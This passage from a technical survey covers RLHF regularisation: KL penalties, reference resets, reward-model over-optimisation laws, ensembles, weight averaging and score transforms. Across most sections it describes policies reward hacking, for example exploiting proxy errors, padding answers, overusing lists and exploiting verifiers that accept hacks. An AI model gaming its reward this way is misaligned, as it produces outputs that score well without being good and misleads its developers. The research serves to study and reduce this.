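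Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. They plotted both models' scores on 30,000 random token sequences, and also plotted the scores of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, but the plot for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found none that would raise the average reward much without a large divergence from the starting model. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

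The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and divergence would grow. They also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice, which weakens the reassuring half of the result. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, rules out the catastrophic case. An added term with no upper limit could make that case possible again, even if the reward model is well behaved.

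### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference can also hinder learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training still makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. Training first shifts probability to answers that are better than average but not the best, and a policy that almost never samples the best answer gets almost no signal to return to it.

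The KL penalty does not prevent this. β must be small for the final policy to be nearly optimal, and a penalty that small pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best answer has fallen almost to zero. The result is a worst case with one prompt and exact gradients, so it does not show how often real runs have this problem.

Huang and colleagues analyse the remedy of using a stronger penalty and regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, B's probability went from 0.1 to 0.45. If training then restarts with that policy as the reference, B's probability rises to 0.86, and to 0.98 after another reset. Each round multiplies the odds of B by e^2, so n rounds end at the same policy as a single round with β divided by n, but every round stays close to its own reference.

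NVIDIA had used such resets during the long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with β = 0.0001, described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. NVIDIA then copied the current policy into the reference model and restarted the optimiser, usually when validation scores had stalled or dropped. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. Several resets coincided with other changes, such as new data or more rollouts per prompt, so the resets may not have caused all of the improvement.

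Resetting the reference model lets the policy move any distance from the original model, as long as it moves gradually. If the policy has already learned a hack when the reset happens, the hack becomes part of the reference and the penalty no longer discourages it.

### Who keeps the penalty and who drops it

Developers who drop the penalty mostly train on verifiable tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the open models of the Allen Institute for AI, calls this common practice and justifies it on the grounds that the policy can change more freely and that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths problems, was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of the two available processors.

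The penalty made little difference in an ablation for *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), where the average score was 60.24 with it and 61.11 without. The team still kept it for stability in the larger run that followed. DeepSeek-V3.2 varies the penalty's strength by domain, because a weak penalty or none can give better results in maths. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reduces the penalty on tokens where the original model was uncertain, so that the policy can explore there. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems with more digits than the model had learned to handle.

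The case for keeping the penalty depends partly on the starting model. NVIDIA argues that removing it suits base models, which must change a lot to learn long reasoning. But its own run began with a model that already reasoned coherently, and there the penalty kept training stable and the outputs varied. *Where to Look* (2026) tests a task in which a model must move to a target viewpoint. Reinforcement learning reduced the success rate from the starting model's 24.8% to 15.0% with the stronger penalty (β = 0.05) and to 9.4% with the weaker one (β = 0.01).

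*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term penalized distance from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, so it limited the size of each update and not the total drift. The finding is therefore not evidence for a penalty on drift from the starting model.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the reward comes from. A learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts. A verifier that checks final answers does not become less accurate as the policy's writing changes, though the policy may still exploit a flaw in it. Using a verifier therefore removes one of OpenAI's original reasons for the penalty, but not the concern that the policy will lose other abilities.

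Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. That may be why dropping the penalty often does no visible harm. They also found that a model's divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, closely predicted how much it had forgotten of its old tasks (R² = 0.96). Developers who train without the penalty can still measure this drift on saved copies of the policy, so they don't need to keep the reference model in memory during training.

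Dropping the penalty also affects every other added term. As β approaches zero, the factor e^(w × f / β) grows without limit, so even a bonus of 0.01 would determine which of two otherwise equal answers the policy gives. At NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, that bonus would multiply the odds by e^100. In such runs, the learning rate, the limits on each update and the length of training determine how far a small bonus shifts the policy.

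## Optimising a learned score too far, and penalising uncertain scores

Over-optimisation occurs when preference scores keep rising while the answers get worse. To detect it, developers need a second measure of quality that is not used in training. Human raters could provide this, but tracking quality over a whole training run takes a great many judgements, so OpenAI used a large reward model instead.

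### A gold reward model and its proxies

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

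They optimised with PPO, using a KL penalty in only one set of runs, and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but still shifts the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer had a good gold score again. Single questions are noisy, so the pattern is clear only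 in averages over many questions.

### The fitted law

For PPO, one formula fits the gold curves:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The weight of the KL penalty is also written β, but it is a different quantity.

The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

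d* = e^(α/β − 1)

R(d*) = β × d*

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, a divergence of 20 nats. The score falls to 1.35 at 64 nats, and at 148 nats the policy is no better than before training. For any positive α and β, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

Larger proxies had a lower β and nearly the same α. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak from 1.79 to 2.24 and moves it from 20 to 41 nats, so a modestly better reward model can double the divergence the policy can reach before quality falls. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training than the smaller policy, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

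Best-of-n follows a slightly different formula, d × (α − βd). The team chose it using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula is less reliable near the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues link the constants α and β to two kinds of error. The first is noise, which lowers α. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold score has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1. An answer 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 3 points above average on the gold score. Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, but never makes it fall. The fall, which β captures, requires a second kind of error that grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on data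 with no very long answers may learn that longer answers are better, and then overrate very long ones.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons addresses the second kind of error. If the policy covers the same distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the law predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. In the illustration, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at the old peak from 1.79 to about 3.0. This assumes the constants stay the same in each round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

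### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the runs with a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop at a shorter distance. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalty acted like early stopping, and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows drift even without a penalty.

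A penalty that only stops training early can still be useful, because a developer without a gold score can't see where that score peaks. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a penalty weight high enough to prevent over-optimisation of a single reward model, 0.2, also significantly lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a single training run may not show the trade-off accurately, because a policy taken midway through training may not be the best one at that distance. They therefore trained a separate policy to convergence for each penalty weight.

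In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward any policy can reach at a given divergence and compared it with real runs on summarisation and safety. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. However, the comparison scores policies on the same reward they optimised, so it doesn't show that better optimisation would also raise a gold score.

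The same work proves that the damage from reward errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, because an error in the reward model multiplies an answer's odds by the same factor as an added bonus of the same size.

A stronger penalty isn't always safer, though. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports experiments with a verifier that accepts both correct answers and hacks. In one case, training without a penalty made hacks rarer. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the policy back to the starting model's mix of correct answers and hacks.

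### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution for the KL-penalised reward and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels Z, because Z is the same for both answers to a prompt. Minimising the resulting loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The policy therefore serves as an implicit reward model.

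Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate score to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

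Gao's formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow Gao's exact formula.

Model size mattered more than it did for Gao's policies. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. This may be because a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of that implicit reward model was a poor predictor of summary quality, so developers can't tell from the usual training statistics when quality peaks.

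### Penalising disagreement

Early stopping limits how far the policy can exploit a reward model's errors. Another approach is to lower the reward where errors are likely. A single reward model gives no indication of how reliable its score is. Comparing the scores of several reward models trained with different random seeds gives a rough indication, because the models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar text.

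Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of such an ensemble:

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

variance penalty: R = mean − λ × variance

The third rule counts as an added term in this report, with weight λ. The table applies all three rules to invented scores from three reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
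|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Odd answer that fools one model | 5.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Padded answer that fools all three | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

With the mean, one model's mistake is enough to rank the odd answer above the good one. The minimum and the variance penalty rank the good answer higher. All three rules prefer the padded answer, because the models agree on its high score. The two cautious rules would also mark down an excellent answer if it were unusual enough to make the models' scores differ.

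Both cautious rules depend on how the scores are scaled or centred. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to change with the scale. Taking the minimum requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', that model alone determines the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the reward models' training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

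Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

R = −β log( mean of e^(−r_i/β) )

In the formula's simplest form, β is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula approaches the mean reward when β is very large and the minimum reward when β is close to zero. If the reward is normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which suggests setting λ to 1/(2β) instead of tuning it.

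The λ of 0.5 in the table corresponds to β = 1. For the odd answer, the full formula gives 1.61, whereas the variance penalty gives 0.92, which is lower than any of the three models' scores. At β = 0.1, the two give 1.11 and −13.3. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default, because small ensembles give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. The variance estimate is also uncertain, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. The work is theoretical and does not test whether the suggested λ improves training.

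### Two tests with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained the five proxies in each ensemble on the same data with different seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising the variance of its scores showed no over-optimisation for n up to 12,500. Using the mean score did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

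Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, while a single reward model needed 20 times that weight. In PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean had been exploiting individual models' errors and that the penalty largely prevented it.

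Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 answers was best.

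The team then built ensembles of five reward models. For best-of-n summaries, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting model's. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Under PPO, pretraining ensembles also led to over-optimisation least often. The rule for combining their scores mattered less than the diversity of the models. Taking the mean did about as well as taking the mean minus the standard deviation, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

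The larger reward model that scored these results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with a separate model, Google's PaLM 2, showed more reward hacking in the PPO runs, so an evaluator that shares training data with the reward model can miss some reward hacking.

### Errors that all the models share

Ensembles did not stop several reward hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues looked for by hand. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on an ensemble's mean score, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

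A simple model shows why. Write the score of reward model i as

r_i = q + b + e_i

where q is true quality, b is an error that all the models share and e_i is an error specific to model i. Averaging many models removes e_i and leaves q + b. The variance contains only the e_i, so a variance penalty can't detect b at all. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for trained policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy's gold reward approaches what it would be with the average reward model of that kind. If that average is correct, the ensemble solves the problem. If it is biased, adding models brings the policy closer to the one that the bias favours.

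The models are likely to share errors because they are trained on the same comparisons and usually start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles capture uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but that far from the training data their members often give similar scores because they all extend the same trend. The noise in Coste's experiments was random, so it contained no pattern for all five models to learn, which may partly explain why ensembles looked better there than with real human preferences.

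### Averaging weights

Running five reward models on every rollout takes five times the compute and memory of running one. A single network with several output heads needs less of both, but its heads are less diverse than separate models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall of the gold score and finds that a reward model with three heads did about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each member resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate heads.

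*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the data order, learning rate and starting checkpoint, and then averages their weights instead of their scores. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. It works only because the shared pretraining keeps the networks similar enough that averaging their weights also gives a good model.

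Averaging weights also changes what the reward model relies on. In a simplified two-layer model, if a fraction p of the training runs learn a feature, averaging their scores scales its contribution by p, while averaging their weights scales it by p². A quirk that two runs in ten learn is therefore scaled by 0.2 in an ensemble and by 0.04 in WARM. Consistent with this, when Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the flipped labels.

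On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model, as judged by a larger language model. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse in quality, but going from six to ten did not raise peak quality. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is less informative because they were limited to two members to save compute.

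WARM can't remove shared errors either, because a shortcut that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. WARM also rules out separate pretraining, which was the most effective source of diversity in Eisenstein's experiments. And because it produces only one score, there is no disagreement to penalise.

### Current reward models

Over-optimisation still affects recent models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model against reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The preference scores rose throughout, but scores on outside benchmarks dropped. The counselling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 after 200 steps, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost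 every story contained the word "galactic".

The 2026 papers by Hahami and Monteiro Paes explain when ensembles should work but contain no new tests of whether they reduce reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) provides some new evidence for uncertainty estimates. It addresses GRPO's tendency to amplify small score differences even when the scores are unreliable. Its uncertainty-aware reward model reduced reward hacking on three preference datasets.

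Baldo and colleagues took a different route and penalised specific habits. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and describes at most one new one. A smaller judge then checks every rollout against the current list, and the reward becomes

R = r − 0.5 × (number of listed patterns in the answer)

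The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled rollouts trigger it. Because the language model processes the answers themselves, it can detect a pattern that every member of an ensemble would score highly.

With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing, both higher than the best scores without them. The scores had still declined slightly from the method's own peaks of 3.92 and 62.1. The penalties work only for patterns that the language model detects, and the "Okay" habit spread as before until a penalty explicitly covered it. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not prevent reward hacking, and adding the evolving penalties to the retrained model still improved results.

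## Bounding and reshaping the score

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and transform its preference scores before training on them. The function they apply can cap the scores, rescale them or level off at high values.

One reason to bound the score is that very high scores are often the least reliable. Over-optimisation curves show this for whole training runs, and Baldo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 2026 model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each score into a predicted chance that the policy's answer beats one from the starting model. These predictions tracked the verdicts of a separate language model up to about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points in reward score, but became unreliable above that level.

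Large scores also make PPO's critic harder to train. The critic learns by minimising the square of its prediction error, so an error of 10 points adds 100 times as much to its loss as an error of 1. The advantages depend on the critic's predictions, so poor predictions make the policy's updates erratic.

Finally, a large score swamps small added terms, such as a format bonus.

### Five transforms

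The table applies the common transforms to five answers with scores of −3, 0, 1, 3 and 9. The scores have a mean μ of 2 and a standard deviation s of 4. The last two rows also use a reference score r_ref of 1, the score of a comparison answer to the same prompt.

| Transform | Formula | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
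| Min-max scaling | (r − min) / (max − min) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Standardising | (r − μ) / s | −1.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Log-sigmoid | log sigmoid(r − r_ref) | −4.02 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.0003 |
| Sigmoid | sigmoid(r − r_ref) | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |

Clipping makes all scores beyond a limit equal. Before RLHF existed, researchers used it to train agents on video games, where it could change what the agents learned to do. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost at least 100. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), a ghost was worth no more to an agent with clipped rewards than a pellet, whereas an agent trained with adaptive rescaling learned to hunt ghosts. Agents did worse on some other games without clipping. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that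 if clipping reduces every reward to the same size, the agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how much.

Choosing where to clip a preference score is also hard. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that reward model scores and human evaluations disagreed too much for a few trials to reveal the best limit. It recommends a loose limit combined with other constraints on the policy.

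Min-max scaling and standardising only shift and rescale the scores. The gap between 3 and 9 stays twice as large as the gap between 0 and 3, so a suspiciously high score stays proportionally as far ahead. With min-max scaling, one extreme score also squeezes the others together. If the 9 were a 99, the other four answers would score between 0 and 0.06.

Standardising the score also affects the KL penalty. Most open-source PPO code standardises the score before subtracting the penalty, as *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) notes. The penalty's real strength then depends on how spread out the scores are, which can change during training. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has the same effect.

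The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid both flatten at high preference scores, so the answer that scores 9 gets only about 0.1 more than the answer that scores 3. At low scores, the sigmoid flattens again, but the log-sigmoid keeps falling by almost a full point for every point the preference score drops.

None of these transforms ranks a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, so if the reward model scores a padded answer above a good one, the transform will not reverse that order. It does change how much the policy gains by switching to the padded answer, and how that gain compares with the KL penalty and the other terms.

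### Using the predicted preference as the reward

Fu and colleagues propose two principles for choosing a transform. The reward should have limits, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

R = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, R is the predicted chance that a person would prefer the policy's answer to that reference answer. Early in training the two scores are close, so the sigmoid is near its steepest point, where an extra point of score adds about 0.25 to the reward. Once the policy's answer is 4 points ahead, another point adds less than 0.02. Fu and colleagues averaged R over ten reference answers per prompt, though a single one worked about as well.

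They tested the method on Gemma2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, using PPO, about 33,000 training examples and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). After one pass through the data, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each policy's answers with the starting model's on a public set of prompts, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

The sigmoid reached 70.8%, min-max scaling 67.0% and the weight-averaged reward model WARM 60.7%. The log-sigmoid ended at 47.6%, slightly worse than no training, and the untransformed score ended at 0.1%. Standardising and clipping did no better, and neither did changing the reward model by penalising the size of its scores or adding a separate output for length. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a policy trained on the untransformed score wrote about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens".

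Clipping probably failed because its limits were one standard deviation either side of a running mean, so they could rise along with the scores. In a separate test, fixed ceilings on the reward reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it, lowering the preference score but improving the win rate.

The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% reflects how long training can safely continue more than how good the policy can get. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training. The reward also levels off while the win rate is still high, so developers can use the plateau as a signal to stop without running outside benchmarks. During a second pass of training, win rates fell with min-max scaling and WARM but held up with the sigmoid.

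Further experiments used a second dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with the untransformed score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama 3.1-8B's also collapsed. The sigmoid prevented both failures, while Qwen3-4B-Base was stable with or without it. To check the judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from the runs with the sigmoid. One preferred the policy's answer 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three quarters of the pairs.

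The sigmoid helped less under GRPO. With Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on untransformed scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. DPO, which needs no reward model, reached 74%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, untransformed scores did slightly better, ending at 84% against 81% with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO having no critic for the sigmoid to help stabilise.

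GRPO probably contributes because it already standardises the rewards within each group. Min-max scaling or standardising the preference score beforehand therefore has no effect when that score is the only reward. GRPO also scales up small differences, which can undo the flattening of a sigmoid.

### How much protection a limit gives

Bounding the reward also limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β makes no answer more than e^(B/β) times as probable as the reference model does, so its KL divergence from that model cannot exceed B/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this order. In Fu's main experiment, B was 1 and β was 0.005, which allows up to 200 nats. This limit is too loose to have prevented reward hacking by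 itself, and the flat top of the sigmoid and the steadier critic are better explanations.

Fu and colleagues also prove that bounding the reward bounds the variance of the critic's targets. With their settings that bound is a million, which is too loose to be strong evidence that bounding helps the critic. Their measurements are much stronger evidence, since critic losses were smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

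Wang, Lin and colleagues ask which reward function is best when rewards must stay between 0 and B. If the scores are correct and the developer wants the highest average score after training with a KL penalty, the best choice is a step function that gives B to every answer scoring above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The right threshold for a prompt is the resulting policy's average score. Making any answer above that average more probable raises the average, so each such answer should get the maximum reward.

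This explains why a transform sometimes needs to exaggerate the differences between scores. In one of the paper's examples, the starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training on those values with β = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability to 23%. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%.

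A hard step makes the reward jump at the threshold and treats all good answers alike, so the practical version is a sigmoid centred on the threshold:

R = B × sigmoid(α × (r − m))

Here m is the threshold for the prompt and α sets the steepness. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the sigmoid only for steering a model during text generation, without changing its weights. It gave the highest average score in all six comparisons. A cap at B was less dependable and did worse than the untransformed score in one of two tests. GPT-4 rated the sigmoid's answers as good as or better than those from the untransformed score about 67% of the time, but ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would also exceed 50%.

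### Why summed log-sigmoids act like a logical AND

With several criteria, a plain sum lets a very high score on one make up for failure on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transform that largely prevents this. Their starting point is a definition of the goal. The trained policy should write what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

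π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(good | y)

With β = 1, the best policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(u(y)). The two match if u is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good. If "good" means better than a reference answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives that chance as sigmoid(r − r_ref), so

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

An answer may have to be both helpful and harmless. If the two judgements are independent for a given answer, the chance of passing both is the product of the two chances. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the two transformed scores rewards answers that are likely to pass both.

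In the following example, both scores are measured from their reference, so a negative number is a failure.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Chance of passing both | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78 | −0.25 |
| Very helpful but harmful | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0.998 × 0.27 = 0.27 | −1.32 |

If β = 1 and the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the plain sum makes the harmful answer 2.7 times as probable as the other. The transformed sum instead makes the answer that is good on both 2.9 times as probable as the harmful one.

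The transform also reduces the reward for tiny improvements. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. At β = 1, the raw scores raise the odds of the second answer over the first tenfold, although a reward model can hardly distinguish the two reliably. The transformed scores raise the odds by 1%.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference was a canned refusal for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, a score that only about 15% of the starting model's answers would exceed. When trained on either criterion alone, policies with the transformed reward had higher win rates at every level of divergence. They also used fewer shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional.

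To test both criteria together, the team compared the sum of the transformed scores with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median score on both criteria. The transformed scores won more often, even when the trained model was still close to the starting model. There was little reward hacking to prevent at that point, so the AND effect seems real. However, the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it can miss errors it shares with the reward models used in training.

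Much of the benefit depends on the reference score. Subtracting it without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because a constant for each prompt cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw score, because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary. References also replace weights on the individual criteria. For example, raising the reference for helpfulness makes that criterion harder to satisfy, so training concentrates on it.

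These results fit poorly with the 47.6% that Fu and colleagues measured for the log-sigmoid. One possible reason is a difference in the weight of the KL penalty. When training on a single criterion with the transformed reward, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used KL weights between about 0.02 and 0.14 for helpfulness and between about 0.03 and 0.29 for harmlessness. These are at least four times the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, although the numbers are hard to compare because the reward models differ.

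The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, which is useful when one failure should outweigh everything else in an answer, but a few very low scores can dominate an update. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that process images. A logarithmic reward compared the probability assigned to an action with that of a random guess among four. It could reach at most about 1.4, but fell to about -5.5 at a probability of 0.001. Scaling the term down enough to protect the task reward made its positive values negligible. A plain sigmoid avoids this, but it barely distinguishes a bad answer from a catastrophic one. It gives 0.018 to an answer 4 points below the reference and 0.0003 to one 8 points below.

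### Diminishing returns for each criterion

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics the idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. For a criterion with threshold τ, the version they chose is

above the threshold: u = log(r − τ + 1)

at or below it: u = k × (r − τ)

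The developer sets k, which controls how strongly the reward penalizes scores below the threshold, whereas the log-sigmoid's slope far below the reference is always close to 1. Above the threshold, this reward grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Using the same threshold for every prompt is simpler than estimating references, but it relies on scores being comparable across prompts.

With k = 2 and τ = 0 for both criteria, the answer in the example that is good on both scores 2.20 and the harmful one scores −0.05. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score in their main experiment. Doing the same in the example gives 3.10 to the answer that is good on both and 4 to the harmful one, so the harmful answer still scores higher. The penalty k would have to be above 2.9 to reverse the order.

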